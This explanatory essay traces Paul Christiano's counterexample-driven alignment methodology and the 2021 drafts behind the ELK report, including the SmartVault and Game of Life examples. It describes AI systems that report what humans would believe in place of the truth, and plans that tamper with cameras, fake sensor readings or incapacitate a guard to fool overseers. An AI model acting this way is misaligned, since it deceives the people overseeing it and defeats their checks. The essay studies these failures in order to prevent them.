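Christiano's stories feature networks that simulate physics or deduce conclusions from axioms, though real networks are unlikely to work so neatly. He defends these examples much as the ELK report defends its Bayes nets, arguing that powerful networks will probably still take some simple steps of this kind, and that a method that fails on them in isolation seems unlikely to work when they are part of a larger, messier system. He had seen no alignment proposal that worked *because* a model was complicated. A large model is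 more likely to have some part that people can understand, but it is less likely that they can understand every part.

Messiness could still affect when a method fails. As a deliberately crude example, Christiano and colleagues describe a method that works on Bayes nets with fewer than a billion parameters. It might keep working on a realistic AI with up to a trillion parameters, because most of them would not belong to a single unified model.

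The reply gives good reason to reject methods that fail on simple cases, but less reason to trust methods that pass. One commenter worried that solutions found on toy models would fail on real ones. Christiano expected the surviving algorithm to have roughly the right shape, and planned to move on to more complex cases later.

The method also does little to answer someone who expects real networks to behave well. Even if training on easy questions produced honest answers to hard ones in every network anyone ever built, the breaker would still win by describing a network in which it didn't. Christiano and his co-authors recognize that some people are optimistic about alignment for roughly this reason, but they argue that the theory would still be useful, because knowing how a strategy could fail helps experimenters decide what to measure.

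### Feedback without experiments

Many machine learning researchers told Christiano and his co-authors that theoretical alignment research lacked good feedback and was too weakly connected to real risks. The three authors share many of these concerns and agree that robust progress is very difficult without something like experiment or proof. They intend the game to fill that role. Because both sides work with ideas they believe they can make precise, the authors rarely argue about whether a strategy solves the problem. They say they can trace every counterexample to a situation in which a powerful AI deliberately and irreversibly disempowers humanity.

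The game can show a builder within an afternoon that an idea fails on a stated case, but not whether that case resembles any system people will build. Christiano never claimed otherwise, and he wanted experiments to continue in parallel partly because they might reveal problems nobody had imagined.

The history of amplification suggests another weakness. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, recalled in the comments on *My research methodology* that in about 2016 people had asked how amplification could translate between two languages if the humans involved knew only one of them. Shah thought *Inaccessible Information* mostly restated that objection more clearly and generally four years later, and he asked what had changed to make it convincing.

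Christiano remembered discussing the translation example at a workshop, probably in 2016. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he believed it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He had spent part of that time on applied work. He also said he had been unclear about what a safe system needed to do until he worked through a great many examples, and that there had been too many possible flaws to give each one the attention it deserved.

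Thinking of a counterexample can be quick even when recognizing its importance takes years. The method's rules make it easier to settle a dispute about a particular case, but they don't identify which of a dozen cases points to the central problem.

### What counts as plausible

A story only has to be plausible to defeat a method, so a great deal depends on what "plausible" means. One commenter proposed a scale of five standards, each stricter than the one before:

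| Standard | When a developer is satisfied |
|---|---|
| Naive | She can tell a story about how the method works |
| Typical case | She has looked hard for failures, and none seems the most likely outcome |
| Worst case | She has looked hard and can't think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | She has looked hard and can't think of a logically and physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | She can also write out an argument that the method won't fail, using concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

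The commenter placed Christiano at the third standard, but pointed out that a loose reading of "plausible" would move him towards the fourth and a strict reading towards the second. Christiano replied that he saw little difference between the third and fourth, and no need for a firm line between them. He said the most plausible remaining failure could gradually become less plausible until it was obviously absurd. He saw the fifth as a later stage of the same work, by which point he expected experiments to be replacing much of the theory.

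Shah had a more practical difficulty. He could tell the same story about any method: its designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere except there, and the circumstance then arises. If that counts as a counterexample, no method can survive. Christiano wanted a story to include what the rule is and why following it in that circumstance leads to disaster. He keeps adding details until he either finds a contradiction or is fairly convinced that he could fill in the rest. He can't specify a billion parameters one by one, so he has to judge when to stop. Shah accepted this but doubted that he could apply the method himself, because he didn't share Christiano's intuitions about when to stop.

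In a later review, Ben Pace, who featured the post on the forum LessWrong, similarly listed "plausible failure story", "sufficiently precise algorithm" and "sufficiently doomed" as matters of judgment.

Christiano's reply works for the cases he and his colleagues discuss. The human simulator gives plainly wrong answers to simple questions, which is clearly a problem even without an exact definition of plausibility. The reply works less well if the aim is a procedure that other people could follow. Shah knew this research well and supported the general approach, yet he could not tell from the written instructions when a story was good enough.

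### Whether misalignment is the default

The post originally called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that people should be able to avoid regardless of the facts about networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, objected strongly. He said that he and Christiano agreed such misalignment was the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and that the wording might lead newcomers to think it happened only if someone added unusual code. He also pointed out that nobody could yet describe a way to avoid it concretely enough for an ordinary machine learning engineer to write a skeleton of the program.

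Christiano stood by what he had meant but changed the sentence because two people had found it misleading. He compared the failure to a malicious compressed file that, when opened, makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger. Software without extensive protection may well allow this, so in one sense it is the default. But it is so far from what the programmer wanted that careful design should be able to prevent it, however the mathematics of compression turns out.

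He did not accept that egregious misalignment is the default result when people try to build useful AI without exotic technology or impressive efforts to prevent it, even if it is the default result of optimizing for almost anything. Another commenter defended this view, noting that most possible bridge designs would fall down, but real bridges rarely collapse on the day they open. Someone replied that the comparison worked only because people could sketch a bridge that would stand, and that nobody could yet do the same for AI.

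Yudkowsky was right about the wording, but the method doesn't depend on misalignment being rare, because it starts by assuming that ordinary AI training can go badly wrong. Christiano needs the separate claim that some practical method avoids the failure no matter what networks learn. He conceded that he saw no reason to expect this of bridges, since he doubted that any design could stand in the worst case. For AI, he relied on his intuition that a program searching for ingenious ways to kill its author must contain an avoidable mistake.

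That feeling justifies looking for a solution, but it isn't the concrete solution Yudkowsky asked for. Nine months later, Christiano and his co-authors had explored many strategies for ELK and still had none that worked in the worst case.

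## The drafts of 2021: from honest answers to mismatched models of the world

Christiano restated the problem several times between his methodology post of March 2021 and the ELK report of December. In May he wrote about a model that predicts human answers when it should answer honestly. In June he described the ordinary training method that raises this worry, and then a case in which an AI and a human model the world in different terms. Two posts by people who worked on these ideas with him describe their attempts to solve the problem in detail.

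### Two functions that give the same answers

Christiano's example in May was a model that watches a few days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Developers make the training data by asking people what happened that evening.

A model could learn to answer in two ways, both of which require a world model good enough to predict Alice's evening. The intended model translates the question into the terms of that world model, finds the answer and translates it back into English. The instrumental model uses the same world model to predict what answer people will enter in the training data. If the world model predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow and hide it well, only the intended model's answer will include the blackmail. The ELK report later called the intended model the direct translator and the instrumental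 model the human simulator.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the proposal with Christiano, wrote the two policies as functions in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He imagines a model that turns its input x into a set of basic facts and deduces further statements from them. With D(x) for everything it has deduced and q for the question, the two possible models are:

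M+(x, q) = f+(q, D(x))

M−(x, q) = f−(q, D(x))

The functions f+ and f− differ only in the last step. Suppose an engineer asks the bridge adviser, "Is the bridge sound?" The function f+ must interpret the words. It searches for deduced statements about the girder, finds one about the crack and returns "no". The function f− treats the question as a string of characters. It searches for a deduced statement of the form "when the engineer reads this string, he writes…" and copies the rest, which is "yes".

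Training might produce f− because f− fits people's mistakes and may be much simpler, the two reasons Christiano had given in *Inaccessible Information*. f− needs little more than a pointer to what the world model already predicts people will say, while f+ needs many rules that connect words to the world model.

### Making the honest function pay for itself

Christiano's remedy for the second reason is easiest to follow as bookkeeping. He counted the simplicity of each part of a model in bits, and assumed that every extra bit halves the chance that training arrives at the model. The following figures are invented:

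| Part of the model | Bits |
|---|---|
| The world apart from people | 60 |
| People, including how they use language | 40 |
| f− | 2 |
| f+ | 10 |

Under ordinary training, the model with f− takes 60 + 40 + 2 = 102 bits to specify. The honest model takes 110 because it describes language twice, once in its account of people and once in f+. The 8-bit difference makes the honest model 256 times less likely.

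Christiano wanted to describe language once, in f+, and then use it to work out most of what the model says about people. He imagined filling in the model in two stages:

1. Write down the world apart from people, together with both functions. This costs 60 + 10 + 2 = 72 bits.
2. Fill in the people at random, and start this stage again until f+ and f− agree on every training question.

Most randomly chosen "people" would use words in ways that make no sense, so f− would disagree with f+ almost every time. Suppose 1 in 1,024 of them passes the test. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the test saves 10 of the 40 bits otherwise needed for people. The total is 72 + 30 = 102 bits, the same as for the model with f−. In Christiano's phrase, the intended model has paid for itself. His own example used a trillion bits for the world model, 10,000 for the honest function and 1,000 for the other function.

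The method can't do better than a tie, because training could always pass the test by making one function a copy of the other. The test therefore never saves more than it took to specify f+. Nobody could run the second stage literally, because it would take far too many attempts, but Christiano was fairly optimistic that gradient descent could approximate it by adjusting both stages in small alternating steps.

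To break the tie, he proposed two ways of labelling the data. In the simple process, a person answers the question. In the complex process, people also consult recordings, other witnesses and AI assistants, and do their best to find the truth. Developers test whether the two functions agree on a small set of questions that the simple process gets right. They train the model's answers on a larger set, which includes some cases where the complex process revealed a mistake in the simple one.

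A model that imitates the simple process now fails on the larger set. One that imitates the complex process still fits, but Christiano hoped that it would cost more bits, partly because a model can't easily simulate assistants as large as itself. With 4 bits for this imitator, again invented, the main candidates compare as follows:

| Function that answers | Function it is tested against | Bits for both | Bits saved | Total with the world model |
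|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Imitates the simple process | 12 | 10 | 102 |
| Honest | Imitates the complex process | 14 | 10 | 104 |
| Imitates the complex process | The same function | 4 | 0 | 104 |
| Imitates the complex process | Imitates the simple process | 4 | Less than 2 | More than 102 |

The last row assumes that agreement between the two labelling processes saves few bits. Christiano expected this agreement to reveal little about people, since the two processes usually give the same answer. If it saved more than 2 bits, the wrong model would win. He called the whole set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

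The scheme builds on the common idea that if blackmail might fool the model's overseers, the training data should include some carefully labelled examples of blackmail. Christiano objects to the usual version because a model can learn to imitate the careful labellers too, and nobody can supply examples in which those labellers are wrong.

### Errors the model can see

Neither step helps if the labels contain mistakes that f− can exploit. Christiano did not think people could produce perfect labels, so he aimed for labels without errors the model could identify. Suppose a person counts the chairs in a room and misses one behind a curtain. If the model has no information about that chair, the mistake does no harm, because neither function can use it. The mistake matters only if the model has that information and can also predict that the person will miss the chair.

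He therefore suggested that people compare pairs of answers and give a verdict only when they are confident that one is better. The model itself could help by explaining how they might have gone wrong.

Much of this third step remains in an appendix to the ELK report. Christiano and colleagues give an answer a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, and 0 otherwise. They would train an AI critic to raise doubts about human judgments, and would look for the few training examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter. They also explain that errors in the data could be dealt with later, because a training method that favoured the honest reporter on perfect data would still do so if there were few enough mistakes. Nobody can say how few until they have such a method.

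Christiano and colleagues dropped the central idea of the May post, which addressed a model that reuses what it already knows about people. They argue that preventing this reuse would not solve the problem, because a reporter could build its own model of human reasoning from scratch, and even that might be simpler than honest translation. This version of the failure also needs fewer assumptions, since it can arise in a model of protein folding that contains no people. They describe the change of emphasis as a small step forward.

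Christiano thought almost all the specifics of the May proposal were relatively unlikely to hold up, and he did not know whether he was working on a core difficulty or an unimportant special case. When a reader asked how anyone could tell a "real" answer from any other, Christiano replied that he had no general definition of honesty but could point to answers that were clearly wrong. In his example, a model reports that nobody entered a data centre, when someone had entered, taken control of the drives that held the surveillance logs and erased the evidence.

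### The naive strategy

In June, Christiano described the method he had been trying to repair, which he called the naive training strategy. Developers train an AI to do some task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world at the same time. They use only training questions that people can answer reliably, and hope that the AI will answer other questions just as honestly.

Christiano wanted any knowledge that helps an AI perform its task to be available for answering questions too. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, its owner should be able to learn about the merger by asking. If it expects the merger because it has inferred that the companies' executives have been talking for a month, she should be able to learn about the talks as well. She is asking about the companies, and the AI does not have to explain how it reached its decision.

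This is close to what ELK requires, and it is easier to state than the machinery of the May post. He also dropped May's instrumental model, which only predicted what people would say, and returned to the broader instrumental policy of *Inaccessible Information*, which gives whatever answer earns a low loss. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem just by rewarding something other than imitation.

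Christiano gave the same two reasons as before why training might prefer this policy, and a reader pointed out a third. Most questions have many correct answers that differ in wording, and a model can match a person's exact words only by learning how that person thinks. Christiano agreed that imitation was the wrong target and again proposed penalizing only answers that are unambiguously worse than another answer. The ELK report's success criterion uses almost the same words.

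Over seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had found that many of the optimists expected capable models to generalize in the honest way. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. He thought the sceptics should look for the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

He had long avoided the naive strategy because he feared it would produce the instrumental policy, but he was now less sure that he could avoid using it. Imitative generalization had seemed to offer an alternative, since it would express what a model knows in a form that people can read. He had come to think that it would sometimes need a neural network to translate between the model's thinking and human language, and that training this translator would raise the same difficulties. Christiano and colleagues began their own sequence of proposals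 and counterexamples with the naive strategy, almost unchanged, as the baseline.

### Hubinger's attacks

In July, Hubinger examined how the May proposal counted the bits needed to specify a model. He framed this as a contest between a defender, who proposes a way of favouring simple models, and an attacker, who looks for a bad model that takes fewer bits to specify than the honest one.

He first asked whether there was a problem to solve. A world model that contains people also contains a lot of information about language, and f+ might be able to reuse it without having to learn it again. He thought this very plausible, but described two cases where it would fail. If the world model represents people as networks of neurons, nobody can easily read off what their words mean. If it represents their reasoning at a higher level, it includes their mistakes, and an f+ that copied their use of language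 would copy the mistakes too.

Hubinger then rewrote the proposal in a way that exposed its main weakness. The test that f+ and f− must agree is only one possible test. A model's description can omit anything that its included test already implies, so a bad model can save bits by using a different test.

One such test requires the world model to be free of contradictions. If this saves 6 bits, to continue with the invented figures, the model with f− takes 96 bits instead of 102. Adding the same test to the honest model's own brings it down to 96 bits only if the two tests together save 16. If a consistent world model already contains some information about how people talk, the savings overlap. With an overlap of 3 bits, the honest model needs 112 − 13 = 99 bits, which is 3 more than the model with f−. Hubinger called this the composition problem.

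A more damaging test requires the model to predict one half of each training example from the other half. This determines so much of the world model, probably including human language, that agreement between f+ and f− adds almost nothing. The attack works because the proposal applies its test to the training data, which lets information about the data enter the description without being counted.

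Hubinger's patch was to apply the test to every possible input instead. But people give poor answers about bizarre situations, so f+ and f− should have to agree only on questions that the modelled person ought to understand. Hubinger described two ways to cheat this version:

- **Event-avoiding humans:** the model describes people in a way that rules out complicated events. If nobody ever chooses to live for a million years, it need not describe what someone that old would say. Christiano had noticed in May that training might simplify the world to pass the test, and Hubinger thought this trick probably worked against the original proposal too, though less strongly.
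- **Rocks for brains:** the model describes a person who understands nothing. The test then never applies, and the honest function has to pay its full price.

He found a partial answer to the first. Testing f+ against an older copy of the modelled person removed some of the reward for simplifying the world, which gave the honest model a factor-of-two advantage over the trick. He suspected that repeating the construction would increase this advantage, but had not done the analysis.

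The second seemed to defeat his patched version, just as the prediction test had seemed to defeat the original. He suggested that a list of basic facts about the world might replace the judgment about what a person understands, if someone could specify the list without referring to people. He also left open how to penalize the choice of what goes into each stage, and how to judge what a person should understand without requiring a complete second description of that person.

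Hubinger offered the analysis partly as a view of "Paul-style research" from somebody other than Paul Christiano. Rohin Shah had doubted the method of counterexamples because he could not tell when a failure story was good enough. Hubinger had less trouble because he could settle most disputes by comparing totals, with an attack succeeding if its total was lower. Where his argument relied on a weak premise, he labelled the premise sketchy and often used it for his next attack. But he was working with Christiano, so his success is only modest evidence that strangers could do the same. Hubinger came away optimistic, chiefly because he now thought that researchers had explored very few of the possible ways to train a model.

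A reader of the same post questioned whether f+ is a single function. Asking how to design a chair could yield thousands of true answers, and a model needs information about the asker's values to choose one. f+ then has to predict a person too, so how it should differ from f− is no longer obvious. Christiano replied that the model could debate such questions and use f+ only to check plain matters of fact. The ELK report later restricted itself to plain factual questions.

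The main argument of the ELK report includes none of this bookkeeping. Before Hubinger published the bookkeeping, Christiano had already described a case that the May remedy seemed unable to handle.

### Two models of one world

In his other June post, Christiano gave the human's model of the world four parts. The example and probabilities below are invented:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the bridge example |
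|---|---|---|
| S | The possible histories of the world | Girder sound; girder cracked; girder cracked and the camera replaying old footage |
| P | The probability of each history | 0.949; 0.050; 0.001 |
| Ω | The possible observations | Clean pictures; pictures of damage |
| O | What a person would observe in each history | Clean; damage; clean |

A function called Answer takes a question and a set of probabilities over S, and returns an answer in ordinary language. An ideal human who observes ω first works out how probable each history is in the light of ω, and then applies the function:

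HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The AI sees the same kinds of observation but has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and observation rule O′. Its histories might list the stress at a million points in the steel and the contents of every file on the camera's computer. Answer does not apply to these, so an honest AI needs a map c that takes each history in S′ to the corresponding history in S. It reasons in its own terms and translates at the end:

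IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The map c may be very complicated, and an AI can avoid learning it by using the observations instead. It takes a history from its own model, works out what the camera would show, and infers what a person who saw those pictures would believe. Christiano called this indirect route c*.

Suppose the AI has inferred, from details that mean nothing to an engineer, that the girder is cracked and the camera is replaying old footage. The honest map c takes this to the third history, so the AI reports the crack. On the indirect route, the AI predicts clean pictures. A person who sees clean pictures gives the first history a probability of 0.949 / (0.949 + 0.001), or about 99.9%, so the AI reports that the bridge is sound.

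This draft was the first to state precisely what an honest model has to learn, which is the map c. The May post had described only a translation "between the world-model and natural language". The formulas also showed that the failure does not require human carelessness. The person in HumanAnswer reasons perfectly and is wrong only because the observations are misleading, so better-trained labellers would not help. The failure also no longer depends, as it did in the May post, on the AI having some other reason to model people.

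Christiano also valued that the formulas describe a potentially catastrophic failure without referring to goals, human preferences or agency, which are central to most discussions of alignment. He thought he could make such cases as concrete as anyone liked by specifying the two models in more detail.

### What the map leaves out

Under these formulas, even an honest answer could leave out important facts. If the AI knows about bacteria and people do not, c drops the information about them, and people learn only that Alice is ill. If the AI is building tiny machines that could overpower everyone, c might drop that information too.

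Christiano had expected this to be a severe problem, but on reflection decided it was probably manageable. He reasoned that events people can't understand are dangerous only if they have consequences people can understand. For example, if the machines biased people's decisions towards making paperclips, the individual decisions might look random, but an AI that knew about the bias could report the pattern without explaining the machines. He was not certain of this argument, but it allows a solver to set aside alien concepts and concentrate on misleading observations. The ELK report does the same by limiting itself to narrow elicitation.

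The remedy from May did not seem to solve the remaining problem. Under it, the honest model would use c to work out how people talk, and the bits this saved would offset the bits needed to specify c. But the dishonest model needs the human's world model instead of c, and it can save bits on that because the two world models describe the same world and must roughly agree about what the cameras show. People probably formed their world model by looking for something simple that fits what they see, so it should take few bits to describe. There is no similar reason to expect c to have a short description. Christiano called the argument shaky and wanted to test it on worked examples.

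One of several ways forward he listed was to use the fact that c ought to be smooth. If the AI's model changes slightly, so that the replayed footage flickers for a second, an honest answer also changes slightly, while the indirect answer jumps from "sound" to "someone has tampered with the camera". He hoped to write this as a condition on c, requiring that making a small change in the AI's terms and then translating give the same result as translating first and then making the change in human terms. He couldn't see how to teach a model what counts as the same small change in S′ without going through the observations again.

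He also considered having AI helpers design increasingly clever sensors, until a model of what the sensors show became more complicated than c. This seemed to him a strange way to learn something the AI already knew.

Christiano later marked the post as superseded by the ELK report. In the report, Christiano and colleagues keep both maps, which they call the direct translator and the human simulator, and look for a reason training should prefer the first. In the main text, they replace the general spaces S and S′ with Bayes nets, which makes it easier to picture how one model's parts might correspond to another's. They also develop the idea about small changes into a penalty for answers that are inconsistent across similar cases.

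### A week on the Game of Life

The worked examples Christiano wanted came from John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and every other cell dies or stays dead. These rules produce blocks that never change, patterns that flicker, and groups of five cells, called gliders, that travel diagonally.

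*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a week that its unnamed author spent working with Christiano on the problem of misleading observations. One of its image files is dated 25 June 2021. The author calls the paper incomplete and probably hard to follow.

In this example the grid is the whole of reality, and the AI models it cell by cell. The human sees a section 10 billion cells on each side, reduced to a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 squares. Each square shows how many of its cells are alive, and the picture refreshes once every 100 million steps. From these counts the human has built a theory with three kinds of thing: still life, which stays put; "soup", which churns at random; and gliders. The theory's rules are rough. For example, soup sometimes produces gliders, and it turns any still life it touches into more soup.

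Developers ask questions in these terms, such as whether a region will be soup 100 frames later, and collect the answers afterwards. The human's theory is too crude to predict those answers, so the AI has to learn the real rules and then translate into the human's terms. The indirect route fails if some soup can regulate itself so that its cell counts never change, because the AI will report it as still life, which is exactly how it looks on the human's screen.

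A story about walls connects this with human safety. Humans want to know whether a distant region is empty, so they send a glider through it and watch whether it comes out. They protect the glider's path with thick walls of still life. An adversary turns part of a wall into self-regulating soup, which reaches the glider and changes its course. The humans still see intact walls and trust the result. An honest AI would tell them that part of the wall was soup.

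The first of two difficulties in training the honest map was that a true translation can sound absurd. The human's theory doesn't distinguish a glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders indefinitely, from the rest of the soup. The AI may therefore truthfully report that a billion gliders are about to emerge from one patch of soup, which the human considers practically impossible. A method that rejects implausible reports would reject some honest ones.

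The second concerns the natural-looking condition that translating the present state and then predicting with the human's rules should give the same result as predicting with the real rules and then translating. This has the same form as Christiano's condition about small changes. A map that translates every state into an empty grid satisfies it perfectly, because an empty grid stays empty. If developers also penalize uncertainty, this favors a map that describes everything in terms of whatever the human's theory predicts most rigidly. The map might even encode the entire world as a computer, inside the human's picture, that calculates the next state, which would satisfy the condition without teaching the humans anything about their walls.

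The post stops there. It posed the problem for one toy world and did not reach an algorithm. The ELK report posed the problem in general and included the toy world in an appendix, and a notice at the top of the post now describes it as obsoleted by the report.

### The same example in the ELK report

In the appendix, Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life to check that their argument still holds when they spell out every part of it. The human sees the total count in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells and has names for five objects. An object of type D, for example, has a count of five and moves diagonally. The human classes anything unfamiliar as either "active" or "stable".

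Each question is about how likely it is that a given object is at a given place and time. Both reporters are written as short programs. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that corresponds to the object, then adds up the AI's probabilities for every history in which that pattern appears at the right place and time. The human simulator extracts the cell counts from each history, works out what a human would conclude from them, and averages the conclusions.

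The two programs have most of their parts in common, so the authors need to compare only two costs. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each object, and this cost grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator must store the human's rules for how objects behave, and this cost grows more slowly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pattern costs one bit per cell and the rules for it cost 20 bits plus the square root of the number of cells:

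| Cells in the object | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 bits | 24 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 30 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 120 bits |

A penalty on complexity would select the honest reporter for small objects, where it is simpler, but the human simulator for large ones. A table, a cat or a diamond contains far more atoms than any of these patterns has cells, though the comparison applies only if an AI would have to specify such things atom by atom.

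## The SmartVault example and what each part of it does

The main text of the ELK report introduces the problem with a guarded diamond, not the Game of Life. Christiano and colleagues return to the diamond for almost every strategy they consider.

### From a plan to a rating

The SmartVault is a building with many sensors and many actuators, the devices that act on the room. Used in the right combinations, they could stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but she does not know how to operate the actuators, so she trains an AI to do it. The AI chooses what to do in five steps:

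1. The camera records the room. This is the first part of the video.
2. A search procedure proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The predictor takes the first part of the video and the proposed actions, and forecasts the second part, which is what the camera will show if the vault carries them out.
4. Another model, trained on human ratings of such videos, predicts how people would rate the forecast.
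5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 for other sequences, and the vault carries out the one with the highest predicted rating.

The SmartVault example is a simplified version of the 2018 unaligned benchmark, set in a single room. The reader can picture the search as trying every possible sequence of actions in turn. A realistic planner would contain other learned models, and Christiano and colleagues say ELK would matter for each of those too.

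With invented ratings out of 10, four plans for the night of a robbery might compare as follows:

| Plan | Forecast video | The diamond | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | A thief takes the diamond | Stolen | 1 |
| Drop a steel gate | The thief runs off and the gate dents the floor | Safe | 8 |
| Let the thief swap in a perfect fake during a half-second blackout | The picture flickers, then shows a diamond | Stolen | 9 |
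| Feed the camera a recording of a quiet night | A quiet room with a diamond | Stolen | 10 |

The ratings depend only on the second column, so the vault plays the recording. Every component worked correctly: the predictor predicted the video, the rating model predicted what people would say, and the search found the highest score.

### What the details are for

Whether a diamond is on a pedestal is a plain physical fact. If the question were instead whether an AI running a hospital was caring well for its patients, a builder and a breaker could spend a long time debating what good care means. Christiano and colleagues also keep to clear cases of theft, such as quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running away with the real one. They would not build a counterexample on a borderline case, such as replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years.

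The plans are too complicated for people to follow, so the owner cannot avoid the problem by reading each plan before she approves it. She can still understand the result, because she knows what it means for the diamond to be gone even if she could never work out how the thief got in.

The owner can also ask about the room without deciding whether the AI is "trying" to rob her or is "lying". The predictor only makes forecasts, and the search picked the recording because it scored well. Someone who doubts that machines have intentions can therefore still accept that the owner has a problem.

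If the AI correctly predicts that the screen will show a quiet room while a thief walks through the real one, something in its computation must reflect the tampering. A predictor that took no account of the recording would wrongly forecast a thief on the screen. This is the sense in which the AI "knows" that its camera is showing a recording.

This argument is stronger for the tampering than for the diamond. Once the camera is permanently cut off from the room, the real diamond's position no longer affects the video, and a predictor that avoids unnecessary computation might stop tracking it. Some readers of the report raised cases like this. The owner would do better to ask whether the video shows what is really happening in the room.

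### Why more cameras do not settle it

Most people first suggest installing more cameras and having them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the cameras would hold up against a very capable system. They also think it is dangerous and unstable for an owner to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from her own security system. Sending a guard to look has the same problem, because a guard is another kind of sensor. In the worst case, the system incapacitates him and writes his report itself.

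A subtler proposal is to hide some of the sensors from the predictor. The owner trains the predictor on the camera alone, and shows readings from microphones and seismographs only to the people who label the training answers. If a thief fools the camera but shakes the floor, the labels will be right, and a reporter that reasons from the camera alone will answer incorrectly.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* replies that training might produce a reporter that predicts every sensor's reading and then gives the conclusion a person would draw from all of them. This might take little extra computation, since the AI may be able to notice the hidden sensors or guess their positions from the owner's past actions.

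Some tampering might escape every possible sensor. ARC imagines tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with copies that behave like the originals when tested. If someone broke an egg, the machines would produce the sound of the shell cracking and then the yolk.

The owner could also wait until the plan is over and then ask a second AI for an experiment that exposes any tampering. But an experiment can itself involve tampering, and so produce evidence of trouble in an untouched vault. She might therefore trust only short experiments, assuming that it takes less time to expose tampering that has already happened than to stage it.

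ARC gives a case where this goes wrong. Suppose tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps can be undone and revealed in N steps. A 200-step job then takes 10 steps to reveal, and a 3,100-step job takes 300. Since 300 steps is more than the 200 needed to stage the smaller job from scratch, the more thoroughly compromised vault would pass as clean.

ARC claims only that these failures are possible, and the owner of a real vault should certainly buy the cameras.

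### The reporter and the obvious way to train it

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as working in two stages. The first infers what is happening, and the second turns the result into a video. Real networks may not divide so neatly, but the picture shows where to attach the reporter. Developers add it to the first stage as a second output, called a head. The original head produces the video, and the new one takes a question and produces an answer. Both use the first stage's computation, so the reporter has access to anything that stage has inferred about the recording.

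The baseline strategy applies Christiano's naive strategy of June 2021 to the vault, training the reporter on easy questions and then asking it hard ones. Developers first let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can tell what happened from the video and the actions. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices. Once the reporter answers questions about the weak AI's actions well, developers ask it about plans from a much stronger AI.

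Christiano and his co-authors find this plausible at first sight. The predictor already has to understand the situation to make its forecast, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer a question.

### Two reporters in a Bayes net

To test the strategy, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor figures out what is going on by doing inference in a Bayes net. One node represents the actions, and two represent the first and second parts of the video. The others can represent facts as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as narrow as the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor sets the actions and the first part of the video to their actual values, calculates the probabilities of everything else, and outputs those for the second part of the video.

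The people who label the training data have a different net from the predictor's. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer the rest, and answer each question from the relevant nodes. One of their nodes might be the diamond's location, with the values "in the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Instead of that node, the predictor might have one for every point in space, recording what is there.

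The direct translator works out the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. For the diamond's location, it searches the points in space for the diamond and checks which of the human node's three values fits. It then answers the question as a person with those values in mind would.

The human simulator copies only the actions, the first part of the video and the predicted second part. It then does inference in the human net, as a person would after watching that video. Its answers therefore reflect what a person would believe, while the direct translator reports what a person should believe given everything the predictor has inferred.

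Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot precisely specify the functions that connect the two nets, or even explain why such functions should exist. Their rough idea is that both nets predict well because both correspond to reality, so a translation could go from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net. They think they can start work without a general answer because they can choose test cases where the right translation is obvious.

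### A thousand easy nights and one hard one

Suppose the weak AI runs the vault for 1,000 nights, and developers ask one question about each: "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The diamond stays put on 700 nights and a thief takes it on 300, and all the labels are correct. The direct translator matches the labels because it reads the diamond's position from the predictor's net, and the human simulator matches them because the video and the actions make the position obvious. Their losses are equal, so the data gives no basis for choosing between them.

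Now suppose that on 20 of the 300 nights the thief left a glass copy. The labellers missed a faint difference in how it caught the light, so they answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no".

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatches when all labels are correct | 0 | 0 |
| Mismatches when 20 labels are wrong | 20 | 0 |
| True answers when 20 labels are wrong | 1,000 | 980 |

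If each mismatch adds 1 to the loss and each match adds 0, the direct translator has an average loss of 0.02 and the human simulator has a loss of 0, so training favours the human simulator even though it is right less often.

The human simulator gains this advantage only from mistakes it can predict. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would do no harm. By the same reasoning, 1,000 examples would require a rate well below 1 in 1,000, but these labellers made 20 mistakes. Even with perfect labels, the baseline fails because the human simulator and the honest reporter fit them equally well.

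On night 1,001 the strong AI takes over. Its plan uses a fault in the camera's circuits that depends on undiscovered physics, so the camera shows a diamond all night while a thief carries the real one away. The predictor forecasts the video correctly and gives a 98% probability that the pedestal is empty. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no", but the human simulator answers "yes" because anyone who watched the video would say so. No training label could have corrected the human simulator, since the people who write the labels would have made the same mistake.

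The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this kind of case with two worlds that have identical forecast videos, although the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. When asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers "yes" for both worlds, while the direct translator answers "no" for the world where it was stolen and "yes" for the other.

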